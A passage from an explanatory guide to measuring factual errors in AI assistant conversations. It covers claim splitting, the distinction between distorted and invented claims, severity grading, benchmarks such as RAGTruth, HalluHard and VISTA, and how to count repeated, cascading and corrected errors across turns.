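Some statements also lose their meaning when a splitter divides them too finely. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that impeachment should be for serious misconduct and not for political disagreements. Splitting this into "Johnson's impeachment set a precedent" and "impeachment is for serious misconduct" loses what the precedent established.

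VeriScore therefore allows a claim to have several parts. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one claim with three parts (the founding, the year and the place), and it counts as supported only if the evidence supports all three. A wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported, and the label doesn't show which part failed. Recording the failing part alongside the label helps separate distorted claims from invented ones in the count.

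### Common failures in dialogue

Most of these methods were developed for biographies and other long answers. Conversation is harder to split because speakers leave out whatever the other person already knows.

A one-word answer is the extreme case. If a visitor asks a library's assistant, "Are you open on Sundays?" and it wrongly replies, "Yes", the reply contains a false claim, but a splitter given only the reply will find no claim. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a system for detecting false claims, solves this by treating the question as part of the text, so the reply becomes "The library is open on Sundays". If the visitor had asked, "Are you open on Sundays, and is it free to join?", the same "Yes" would contain two claims.

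Pronouns can refer to something much earlier in the conversation. A visitor might mention the reading room, ask several questions about fines, and then ask, "How many seats does it have?" VeriScore includes the question when it extracts claims from an answer, but this question also contains the pronoun, and the reading room might be well outside the three-sentence window. The simplest remedy is to give the splitter the whole conversation up to that point, even when it processes one turn at a time, as VISTA does.

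Lists need care because details belong to particular items. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* gives the example of a sentence about Marie Curie's two Nobel Prizes, for physics in 1903 and for chemistry in 1911. This should become two claims, each with its own year. A list can also imply that it is complete. If the assistant tells a library visitor, "To join, you need photo ID and proof of address", and the library also requires a parent's signature, both listed items are correct but aren't enough to get a card. Splitting the sentence into two claims misses this error. When a list seems meant to be complete, it helps to add a third claim, "Nothing else is needed to join".

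(Small claims from lists are also awkward for systems that check a claim by turning it into a question and asking the model again. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". If the question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", the model could correctly answer "comedian", and the system would treat the difference as a sign of error.)

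A claim taken from a conditional sentence has to keep its condition. Suppose the assistant correctly wrote, "Membership is free if you live in the town." If the splitter shortens this to "Membership is free", it distorts the claim, and the checker will count the distortion as the assistant's error. It is also wrong to extract "You live in the town", since the assistant never asserted that.

Splitting causes a similar problem with negation. "The library isn't open on Sundays or Mondays" contains two claims, and both need the "isn't". A splitter that keeps it in only one of them reverses the other. Words such as "all" and "only" also have to stay with the negation. "Membership isn't free for everyone" matches the leaflet, but "Membership isn't free" would mislead a town resident.

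### Testing the split

Checking a sample of the split by hand before labelling anything can catch most of these failures. Xu and colleagues use three tests, which they adapted from Metropolitansky and Larson, and it makes sense to add a fourth for duplicates:

- **Nothing added.** The conversation supports every claim as something the assistant actually said or implied.
- **Nothing lost.** The claims together cover all the verifiable information in the reply.
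- **Readable alone.** A person who hasn't read the conversation can understand each claim.
- **No duplicates.** No two claims overlap so much that one fact counts twice.

The last test matters because duplicates give some facts more weight than others. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had split one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house weren't a museum, that one mistake would count as three errors.

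The first two tests require the full list of claims and the original exchange. For the third, the tester should see each claim on its own, because anyone who has just read the conversation will fill in the missing context without noticing. Xu and colleagues set up their automatic tests this way.

Hiding the reference from whoever does the splitting is also safer. If the assistant said "Membership is free", a language model that had read the leaflet might write "Membership is free for town residents", and the assistant's mistake would not be counted.

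Current models can split straightforward text into claims very well. Bouchard and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash split answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 of the answers by hand. Only one claim was unfaithful to its answer, and three claims were missing. The main weakness was that another 13 claims were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text.

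They didn't report on duplicates, and 15 responses is a small sample. The texts were long, factual answers to single requests, with no one-word replies and no pronouns referring to earlier turns, so the share of unreadable claims would probably be higher in conversation. If a checker marked all 13 unreadable claims out of 410 as unsupported, they would add about 3 percentage points to the error rate. That makes little difference for a model that gets 30% of its claims wrong, but for a model that gets 1% wrong, most of the measured errors would come from the splitting.

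## Telling conveyed, distorted and invented claims apart

After listing the claims, the checker labels each one as conveyed, distorted or invented. It is usually fairly easy to tell whether the reference supports a claim, but harder to tell whether an unsupported claim is distorted or invented. The terms in the literature don't help much, because researchers have used the same two words for at least three different distinctions.

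### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Maynez and colleagues divided errors in automatic summaries into *intrinsic* errors, which misuse material from the source document, and *extrinsic* errors, which add material from outside it. One source article was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. A summary called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which was an intrinsic error because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article. Another called Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith", which was an extrinsic error because the article doesn't mention anyone called Nigel.

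Ji and colleagues kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them differently. In their survey, an error is intrinsic if the source contradicts it and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm it nor rule it out. In their example, a source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and a summary dates it to 2021, which they call intrinsic because the dates conflict. Under the older test it would be extrinsic, because 2021 doesn't appear in the source. The London examples also swap labels. "Nigel" becomes intrinsic because the article contradicts it, and the claim that Khan had been mayor becomes extrinsic because the article doesn't settle whether he ever was.

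These are two separate questions, and their answers can combine in four ways for any error. The table shows each combination for the library. The claims in the top row are additions, and those in the bottom row come from the dialogue.

| | The leaflet rules it out | The leaflet doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuses material in the leaflet** | Late books cost 2 pounds a day. | Ada Brook designed the building in 1912. |
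| **Brings in outside material** | The library is open Tuesday to Sunday. | The building won a national architecture prize. |

In the top row, 2 pounds is actually the limit on fines, and 1912 is the year the library opened, which might not be the year Brook designed it. The two tests agree about the 2-pound fine (intrinsic) and the prize (extrinsic). Textbook examples tend to be like these two, which may be why the change of definition is easy to miss. The tests disagree about the other two claims.

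Neither test separates distorted claims from invented ones. Both claims in the top row are distorted, and the prize is invented, but the remaining cell can contain either kind. "The library is open Tuesday to Sunday" is distorted because it misstates the opening days. "The library runs a film club on Sunday mornings" conflicts with the same line of the leaflet, but it is invented because the leaflet mentions no clubs.

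*HalluLens* draws the third distinction, calling a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the supplied context. Claims that the context neither supports nor contradicts also count as intrinsic, so the library's prize is intrinsic here, although it was extrinsic under the other two definitions. Hajji and colleagues use the newer definition but credit it to Ji and colleagues, whose survey defines the terms differently.

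Checking claims against a model's training data can help developers decide how to fix an error. HalluLens gives the example of a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer was wrong by late 2024, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it matched the training data. Developers would therefore need to supply newer data rather than improve how the model learns.

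Someone checking a conversation usually can't see the training data, though. HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned a fact from somewhere else, so a claim that conflicts with Wikipedia may still agree with the training data.

The safest choice is therefore to avoid "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in a count, or at least to define them. Many researchers don't define even the broader term "hallucination". Kim and colleagues note that the share of papers that explicitly define it has fallen steadily since 2021, and that most report a single error rate without separating the types.

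### A labelling procedure

There is no standard method for sorting claims into conveyed, distorted and invented. The following procedure is a synthesis of the distinctions above:

1. Does the reference support the claim as stated? If so, label it conveyed.
2. If not, does the reference contain a fact that the claim is evidently reporting? If so, label it distorted and record what changed.
3. If not, label it invented. Checking it against the world is optional.

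The second step requires judgement. It helps to write down the question the claim answers, then look for an answer in the reference. "The library is open Tuesday to Sunday" answers "When is the library open?" The leaflet gives a different answer, so the claim is distorted. The claim about the prize answers "Has the building won any prizes?", which the leaflet doesn't address, so the claim is invented.

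Eight kinds of change cover most distortions:

| What changed | In the leaflet | Distorted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ada Brook | Anna Brook designed the building. |
| Number | 40 seats | The reading room has 60 seats. |
| Time | Tuesday to Saturday | The library is open Tuesday to Sunday. |
| Scope | 40 seats in the reading room | The whole library has 40 seats. |
| Condition | free for town residents | Library membership is free. |
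| Certainty | opened in 1912 | The library probably opened in 1912. |
| Cause | five opening days; 40 seats | The library opens only five days a week because the reading room has just 40 seats. |
| Attribution | the library's own statement | According to the town council, late books cost 10 pence a day. |

The error in the causal claim is easy to miss because both halves are correct and only the word "because" is wrong. A splitter that turned the sentence into two claims would hide the error.

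Recording what changed takes a few seconds per claim and makes the results much more useful. An assistant that keeps dropping conditions probably needs a different fix from one that mixes up numbers, even if their error rates are the same. In the library dialogue, one distortion changes a time and the other changes a condition.

### Would one small change make it right?

One shortcut is to call a claim distorted if one small change would make it match the reference, and invented if not. This gives the right labels for the library dialogue. Changing "Sunday" to "Saturday" corrects the opening days, and adding "for town residents" corrects the membership rule. No small change would make the claim about the prize match the leaflet, so it counts as invented.

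But the rule can misclassify both invented and distorted claims. Replacing "café" with "library" would correct "The café is open Tuesday to Saturday", but the leaflet doesn't mention a café, so the assistant has invented one. "Late books cost 20 pence a week" needs two changes, to the amount and the period, but it is clearly a distorted version of the daily fine.

Under this rule, the label for the same error can also depend on how the text is split into claims. If "The library is open Tuesday to Sunday, 10 to 6" is treated as a single claim, correcting it means changing both the days and the hours. If it is split into two claims, each needs only one change.

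Measuring how similar the wrong answer is to the right one has the same weakness. *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (Das, Saha and Srihari, 2023) studied a chatbot built on GPT-2, an early language model, that took its facts from a database of linked entries. When the chatbot introduced a name that the relevant part of the database didn't support, annotators called the error "soft" if the name resembled the expected one and "hard" if it didn't. Soft errors appeared in 9% to 16% of replies and hard ones in 3% to 10%, depending on how the chatbot chose its words. The paper classes both as extrinsic, but under the procedure above many soft errors would probably count as distorted, since they are near misses for a fact the chatbot should have given.

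However, resemblance doesn't reliably show how much the meaning changed. When Das and colleagues produced soft errors artificially, some of the swaps replaced a film's title with its director's name. The two are closely related, but replacing a film with a person changes the meaning considerably.

### Borderline cases

Some claims are hard to label even with the procedure. The checker needs a rule for each type of hard claim before starting, or similar claims will get different labels.

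A **dropped qualifier** is a distortion if the claim covers cases that the reference doesn't. "Library membership is free" covers people from other towns, so it is distorted. If the visitor had mentioned living in the town, the assistant's reply could fairly be read as being about that visitor. The splitter should then write the claim as "Library membership is free for this visitor", which is conveyed.

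**Rounding** is harmless if the listener can tell that the figure is approximate and if it is close enough to the true value for the purpose. "The reading room has about 40 seats" and "The library is more than a hundred years old" both count as conveyed, but "nearly 50 seats" is distorted. The acceptable margin depends on what people will do with the number. If the leaflet gave the closing time as 4:40, "around 5" would be normal in conversation, but a visitor who relied on it and arrived at 4:50 would be too late.

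**Merged facts** are harder to notice because every part of the claim appears in the reference. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 AI responses with the errors marked, includes an example about pregnancy. The source recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks and gives 24 to 30 weeks as the best time for pictures. The model's answer recommends 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". This claim is distorted because it uses the wider range for the best pictures, but a checker who only looked for the numbers would find both in the source and pass it.

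**Changes in certainty** are distortions whether they make a claim sound more or less certain, but overstatement tends to matter more. If the leaflet said the library planned to open on Sundays from June, "The library opens on Sundays from June" would present the plan as a fact, and visitors would waste a trip if the plan fell through.

Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination excludes vague hedges such as "likely" and includes a probability only if it is specific enough to be wrong, such as "70% likely". In ordinary conversation, this would leave most hedges unchecked. A rougher rule seems more practical. The checker decides whether the claim and the reference each present something as possible, probable or certain, and counts a distortion if the two don't match.

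A **misleading omission**, such as leaving out the 2-pound limit on fines, is the hardest case. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) would allow this to count as an intrinsic hallucination, since that category includes omitting crucial details in a way that misrepresents the source.

Still, the fine differs somewhat from the membership rule, because the daily charge is right for everyone during the first 20 days, while "free" may be wrong for a non-resident from the start. One solution is to label the claim about the fine as conveyed and add a flag for a misleading omission. Anyone who uses the labels can then choose whether to count it as an error. In the library dialogue, three of the seven claims are errors, or four if the flagged claim is included.

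### Overgeneralisation

Summaries of scientific research often contain several of these problems at once. A study might find that one dose helped one group of patients for six months. If an assistant reports that "the drug is effective", it has left out the dose, the group and the time limit, although it hasn't completely made anything up.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this pattern in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They compared each summary with the original abstract or article and looked for three kinds of broadening:

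- **Leaving out the quantity or group.** A finding about specific people becomes a general statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- **Moving from past to present tense.** One study found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a type of extra heartbeat. The summary stated that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- **Turning a description into advice.** A study described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for certain patients. The summary stated that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

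In summaries of 100 medical abstracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet introduced a broader conclusion absent from the original in 14% of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48% and LLaMA 3.3 70B in 71%. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the figures shouldn't be taken as current. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies often made such conclusions more frequent. With that instruction, the rate rose to 61% for ChatGPT-4o and from 29% to 67% for DeepSeek, but fell to 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

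People also simplify research when they summarise it, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared some of the models with experts who write summaries for doctors. They used 100 medical articles that the experts had already summarised. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts.

These percentages are the share of summaries that had at least one broad conclusion where the original had none. They aren't rates of distorted claims, because each summary counted once however many claims it contained. Peters and Chin-Yee identified broad conclusions by the form of the sentence. They didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader conclusion, and they acknowledge that general statements are sometimes both justified and useful.

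Treating every change of tense as a distortion seems too strict for a claim count. "Surgery is associated with fewer cancers" and "surgery was associated with fewer cancers" will mean much the same to most readers. Leaving out the dose, the patient group or the length of the study is more serious, because a reader may then apply the result to people it doesn't cover. It is best to label those omissions distortions of scope or condition, and to record changes of tense separately.

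The labels also depend on who or what checks the claims. *Generics in science communication* (2026) finds that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general scientific statements differently. It warns that chatbots may summarise findings more broadly than the scientists who produced them would accept. A model that labels claims might therefore accept a generalisation that the researchers would reject.

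### Conflict and baseless information

RAGTruth's labels are probably the closest published match to distorted and invented. Niu and colleagues collected answers to everyday questions, descriptions of businesses and news summaries from six models, all now outdated. The models had source material for each task. Annotators marked every span that the source didn't support and gave it one of four labels:

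| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of the injured people travelled by road, but the response has them airlifted. |
| Subtle conflict | A law covers "disparaging" trademarks, but the response has "disqualified" ones. |
| Evident baseless information | A restaurant offers takeaway, and the response adds delivery. |
| Subtle baseless information | A recipe calls for onions, and the response makes them cooked onions. |

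RAGTruth's conflicts are mostly distorted claims and its baseless information is mostly invented claims, but the match isn't perfect. In the onion example, RAGTruth labels "cooked" as baseless because it is an addition. A checker given a full claim such as "Stir in cooked onions" would probably call it distorted, since the recipe contains the same instruction without that word.

In another of their examples, a customer review praises a restaurant's "amazing happy hour", and the response adds that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. The source mentions the happy hour but not the times, so if the splitter produces two claims, the first is conveyed and the second is invented.

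Missing information needs its own rule. Some of the business records had blank fields, and models often treated a blank as "no". For example, a model might say that a restaurant doesn't accept reservations when its record had no information about them. Niu and colleagues labelled these errors as baseless and added a flag so that other researchers could treat them differently. About 11% of all marked spans had this flag. Another 13% had a flag for information that was absent from the source but might be true, which corresponds to the optional check at the end of the procedure above.

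Baseless information was much more common than conflict in RAGTruth, and it also seems easier for some detectors to find. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) tested a method that looks for parts of a response that don't correspond to the source. It found 76% of the characters in evident baseless information but only 16% of those in evident conflicts. The researchers suggest that baseless information stands out because it often contains material absent from the source. A wrong number in an otherwise accurate sentence is much harder to notice.

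This makes a single error rate risky. If a detector misses most distortions, an assistant that distorts facts will look better than one that invents them, even if it makes as many mistakes. Researchers often merge the labels anyway. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reduces RAGTruth's labels to one yes-or-no label per response, and acknowledges that this discards the type and severity of each error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses RAGTruth as its test of "intrinsic" hallucination. That fits the HalluLens definition, but most RAGTruth errors would be extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition.

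### Severity grades

Recording how serious each error is can also be useful. Niu and colleagues call evident errors more severe than subtle ones, but their definitions mainly reflect how easy an error is to spot. They count misspelled names and incorrect numbers as evident conflicts. By that standard, "Ada Brooke designed the building" would be a more severe error than "Library membership is free", though only the second could cost anyone money.

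*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a method for measuring how reliable a model seems to its users, explains that the usual categories describe how a text relates to its reference but not how it affects the reader. An error that a user notices and ignores therefore gets the same label as one the user acts on.

A severity grade should instead depend on what would happen if someone believed the claim. Under a simple rule, an error is major if a typical reader could lose time, money or something else that matters by acting on it, and minor otherwise. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT also separate major errors from minor ones. The table applies the simple rule to the three errors in the library dialogue.

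| Claim | Label | What changed | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library is open Tuesday to Sunday. | distorted | time | major: a wasted trip |
| Library membership is free. | distorted | condition | major: a possible unexpected fee |
| The library building won a national architecture prize. | invented | nothing to compare | minor |

The invented claim does the least harm, so inventions are not always worse than distortions. But the grade depends on the reader, and the prize might be a major error for someone writing a guide to the town's architecture. The checker should decide who the typical reader is before grading anything. The checker should also keep the grade separate from the label, so that other people can disagree with one without redoing the other.

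### HalluHard

HalluHard, a February 2026 benchmark by Fan and colleagues, counts claims using a different pair of categories. It has 950 initial questions: 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second model asks two follow-ups to each question, so the model being tested answers three times, and it must cite sources for its factual claims.

To keep costs down, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the initial questions in each of the first three subjects and sampled five claims from each response, giving at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model. Sampling a fixed number also prevents a model with very long answers from contributing far more claims than the others.

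A language model then judges each claim. It searches the web up to five times, opens the most promising pages and PDFs, and answers two questions:

1. Does the cited source exist, and are its details correct?
2. Does the source fully support the claim?

The claim counts as hallucinated if the answer to either question is no. The hallucination rate is:

H = (hallucinated claims / extracted and verifiable claims) × 100%

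Coding responses are judged differently because they rarely cite sources. The judge looks for packages that don't exist, incorrect installation commands and incorrect uses of functions. A single error makes the whole response count as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the share of all 600 responses with at least one error.

The table gives the rates for some of the models, which were among the strongest available in late 2025 apart from the small GPT-5-nano.

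| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 71.0% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

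More capable models generally did better, and web search usually helped. But it made little difference to GPT-5.2's results in law, and Opus made slightly more coding errors with web search than without it. In the three subjects with citations, error rates tended to rise as the conversation went on.

The average combines three claim-level rates with a response-level rate for coding, so it needs careful interpretation. Without coding, Opus with web search averages 30.6%, almost the same as when coding is included, but GPT-5.2 with web search rises from 38.2% to 45.7%, which almost doubles the gap between them.

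The judge seems reasonably accurate. Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from 10 responses about research. The judge matched their agreed labels on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source was correct and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. SAFE, which reads only search snippets, matched the labels on 94.0% and 81.8%. In law, a person who reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions agreed with 94% of those about sources and 86% of those about support. Many of the disagreements about support were over how strict to be, such as whether a source had to use the same terms as the claim.

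Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. Without web search, 28.1% of GPT-5.2 thinking's claims had a reference failure and 73.8% had a content failure. With web search, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. The first two figures add up to more than 100% because a claim can fail in both ways. Under the judge's published instructions for legal claims, which Fan and colleagues describe as similar to those for research, a claim with a failed reference automatically fails on content too.

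If we subtract the rate of reference failures from the total hallucination rate, we get the share of claims that cite a real source correctly but aren't fully supported by it.

| Model | Failed reference | Sound reference, unsupported content | Unsupported share of claims with sound references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 49% |
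| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 24% |

Web search removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references. Among claims with a sound reference, the share that were unsupported fell from about two thirds to about half. But many more claims now had a sound reference, so the share of all claims that misreported a real source barely changed. Opus improved much more. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because it cited more encyclopaedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models couldn't open.

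Failed references seem to be inventions, since the cited paper doesn't exist, and unsupported content seems to be distortion, since it misreports a real paper. For instance, in the judge's example of a content failure, a model described SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the SimpleQA paper stresses that its answers shouldn't change over time.

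But the categories don't match exactly. The judge rejected one reference because it gave an article's last page as 644 instead of 645. The article was real, so this is a very minor distortion. Content failures can also be inventions. One response credited a book by Carol Dweck with specific questions for physics teachers to ask, such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The judge found the general advice in the book but not the questions, and failed the claim for being only partly supported, though the human annotators accepted it. If the questions were a separate claim, they would count as invented.

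A failed reference also doesn't show whether the underlying fact is correct. Suppose the library assistant had written, "The library opened in 1912, according to the *Town Gazette*", and no such newspaper existed. HalluHard would count one hallucinated claim. A checker with the leaflet could split the sentence into two claims and label the opening date as conveyed and the newspaper's report as invented.

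## Counting claims that repeat, correct or contradict earlier turns

So far, each of the seven claims in the library dialogue has been labeled independently. In a longer conversation, the assistant may repeat a mistake, take it back or contradict itself, and the checker needs a rule for each case.

Suppose the visitor asks a third question, "So I can come on Sunday?", and the assistant replies, "Yes." Written out in full, the claim is that the library is open on Sundays. That claim is distorted, but the assistant has already made the same mistake once.

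### Repeated errors

If the checker counts every statement, the dialogue now has 4 errors in 8 claims (50%). If the checker counts each distinct claim once, the dialogue still has 3 errors in 7 (43%). The first count measures how often the visitor hears something wrong, and the second measures how many different mistakes the assistant has made.

Repeating true claims can lower an assistant's error rate by statements. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. If the library assistant added three reminders that the hours are 9 to 5, its rate by statements would fall from 4 in 8 to 4 in 11, while its rate by distinct claims would stay at 3 in 7. However, the count of distinct claims leaves out the "Yes", which is arguably the worst error in the conversation because the visitor asked a direct question and will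 probably act on the answer.

Counting distinct claims also requires a rule for when two claims are the same. "The library is open Tuesday to Sunday" implies "The library is open on Sundays", but not the other way round. If only exact equivalents count as repeats, the "Yes" is a new claim and both methods give 4 in 8. The figure of 3 in 7 is correct only if a claim also counts as a repeat when an earlier one implies it. That seems the better rule, since the "Yes" gives the visitor no new information.

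Matching claims automatically is riskier. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), a study of AI agents that pass their work along a chain, pairs each claim with the one closest in meaning at the next stage. A similarity score can easily pair "open on Sundays" with "closed on Sundays", so someone should check the pairs before merging any claims.

In single texts, removing repeats usually makes little difference. *DnDScore* (2024) found that removing them changed scores by less than two percent for most ways of splitting the text, and by almost four percent for one. *TriQua* (2026) found that counting repeated facts once brought the total closer to human annotators' total. Many of the repeats in those texts came from the splitting itself. In conversation, users also ask the same thing again, so removing repeats could have a larger effect.

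A compromise is to count repeats at a reduced weight. Researchers faced a similar problem with programs that keep a record of what a user wants, such as a cheap restaurant. The standard score marks a turn as correct only if the whole record is correct. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) found that one early mistake usually kept the score at zero until the end of the dialogue. *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) therefore reduces the penalty for a turn whose only error comes from an earlier one. The penalty after *d* turns is:

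w = e^(−λd), where λ = −ln(1 − p) / t

Here *t* is the number of turns after which a mistake should have lost a share *p* of its weight. If we adapt this to claims and let a mistake lose half its weight after two turns, the "Yes" in turn 3 counts as half an error and half a claim. The result is 3.5 errors in 7.5 claims, or 47%. Reporting both simple counts seems better, because a reader can't recover either from the weighted result.

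### Errors that lead to other errors

A later error can also build on an earlier one without repeating it. If the assistant had replied, "Yes, and Sunday is our quietest day", the second half would be a new invented claim that depends on the old mistake. It should count as a separate error, with a note linking it to the earlier one.

Showing that the earlier error caused the later one is harder. In the DiaHalu conversations that contained hallucinations, Chen and colleagues found that the share of rounds with a hallucination both in that round and in an earlier one grew as the conversations went on. They took this as evidence of snowballing. But the share would grow anyway, because later rounds have more rounds before them. If every round had an independent 20% chance of an error, the share would rise from 4% in the second round to 17% in the tenth.

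*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses a better measure, the probability that an answer is wrong given that the previous one was wrong. It tested five models on 238 real patient-doctor conversations from an online forum. GPT-5 answered wrongly 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a fully correct one.

Even that gap doesn't show that errors spread, since some conversations are simply harder than others. To test this, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with the doctors' answers. If earlier mistakes were the main problem, scores should have risen. They fell for three of the five models, including GPT-5, whose average on the third question dropped from 59 to 50 out of 100. The follow-up questions were mostly just harder. (The swap changed more than accuracy, though. The doctors' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so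 the model also lost a lot of context.)

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, tracing 70% to 90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to earlier responses. However, it relied on GPT-4o to identify the cause of each error, and a judge that sees the same mistake twice can't tell whether the model would have made the second one without the first. Fan and colleagues also attribute HalluHard's rising error rates to earlier errors. For a claim count, it is safest to record that one error depends on another without assigning a cause.

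### Corrected errors

Suppose the assistant answers the question about Sunday differently: "No, sorry, I was wrong. The library is open Tuesday to Saturday." This adds a conveyed claim and withdraws a distorted one. The assistant has made 3 errors in 8 claims, but only 2 errors in 7 claims remain after the correction.

The assistant might also reply, "The library is open Tuesday to Saturday", without mentioning its mistake. The visitor then has two conflicting answers and no clear sign of which to believe. It seems right to treat a claim as withdrawn only if the assistant makes clear that it was wrong.

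| Reply to "So I can come on Sunday?" | Errors in all statements | Errors in distinct claims | Errors left standing, in distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | 4 in 8 | 3 in 7 | 3 in 7 |
| A correction that admits the mistake | 3 in 8 | 3 in 8 | 2 in 7 |
| The right days, with no admission | 3 in 8 | 3 in 8 | 3 in 8 |

The count of errors made is the better measure of how reliable each answer is, since a visitor might leave before the correction. The count of errors left uncorrected shows what someone who stays to the end has been told, and it gives the assistant credit for admitting its mistakes. *Honest but Wrong* (2026), a paper on the ethics of retracting honest mistakes, notes that the American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to correct a false statement of material fact they made to a court.

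Corrections can themselves be mistaken. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, use two measures that separate good corrections from bad ones:

- Retraction recall = wrong answers retracted / all wrong answers
- Retraction precision = wrong answers retracted / all answers retracted

In the library dialogue with the admitted mistake, recall is 1 in 3 and precision is 1 in 1. If the assistant had also withdrawn the correct opening year, precision would have fallen to 1 in 2.

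Yang and Jia gave three small models from 2024 their own wrong answers and let them continue writing. Each model had contradicted these answers when questioned separately, so it had the knowledge to correct them. Even so, the models retracted only 1.5% to 26% of the wrong answers (recall), though 77% to 99% of their retractions were right (precision). The study left out reasoning models, which often correct themselves while working through a problem. It also covered only spontaneous retractions, so a count of corrections should record whether the user prompted each one.

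### Claims that rest on an earlier turn

Sometimes the only support for a claim is something said earlier in the conversation. There are three possible rules:

- **Ignore earlier turns.** The "Yes" is wrong because the leaflet rules it out, and the dialogue has 4 errors in 8 statements.
- **Accept any earlier turn as support.** The "Yes" now counts as conveyed because it matches the assistant's first reply, and the total falls to 3 in 8. This measures whether the assistant is consistent, not whether it is right.
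- **Accept an earlier claim only if it passed its own check.** The "Yes" is an error again, but the assistant can safely refer back to facts it has already reported correctly.

The last rule is the most sensible for conversation, and VISTA comes close to it.

### VISTA

Lewis and colleagues presented VISTA at the ACL conference in July 2026. It uses a language model to check a conversation one turn at a time and keeps a running store of earlier claims:

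1. Put any background facts, such as the assistant's name, into the store. (The experiments skipped this step.)
2. Split the assistant's whole turn into claims, using the earlier conversation to work out what words like "it" refer to.
3. Compare each claim with the reference text and the store, and mark it verified or unverifiable.
4. Sort the unverifiable claims into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope and abstention.
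5. Add the verified and out-of-scope claims to the store, then move on to the next turn.
6. At the end, report the share of claims with each label.

Claims that the model correctly labels as errors don't enter the store, so the assistant's first claim about Sunday couldn't support the second. But if the model wrongly verified the first, it would probably verify the second too. Out-of-scope claims enter the store unchecked, so an assistant that claimed to be an engineer could later repeat the claim and have it verified.

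Lewis and colleagues give an example from FaithDial in which the store helps. A speaker compares Elvis Presley, the king of rock and roll, with Michael Jackson, the king of pop. The supplied document covers only Jackson, but Elvis's title had come up earlier, so VISTA could verify both titles.

For the human study, three linguistics students labelled 888 claims from 227 turns in 140 conversations. A model suggested the claims, and the students could add, edit or delete them. The table gives their agreed labels.

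| VISTA label | Claims | Share | Closest label in the library count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 418 | 47.1% | conveyed |
| Lacking evidence | 213 | 24.0% | usually invented |
| Out of scope | 227 | 25.6% | nothing to check |
| Abstention | 22 | 2.5% | recorded separately |
| Contradicted | 8 | 0.9% | usually distorted |

These shares are calculated from the claim counts and differ slightly from the percentages printed in the paper, which are 23.8% lacking evidence and 26.9% out of scope. Neither set measures how common the labels are in ordinary conversation, because Lewis and colleagues deliberately added five conversations with abstentions and five with apparent contradictions from each of the four datasets. Even with these additions, the students agreed on only eight contradicted claims.

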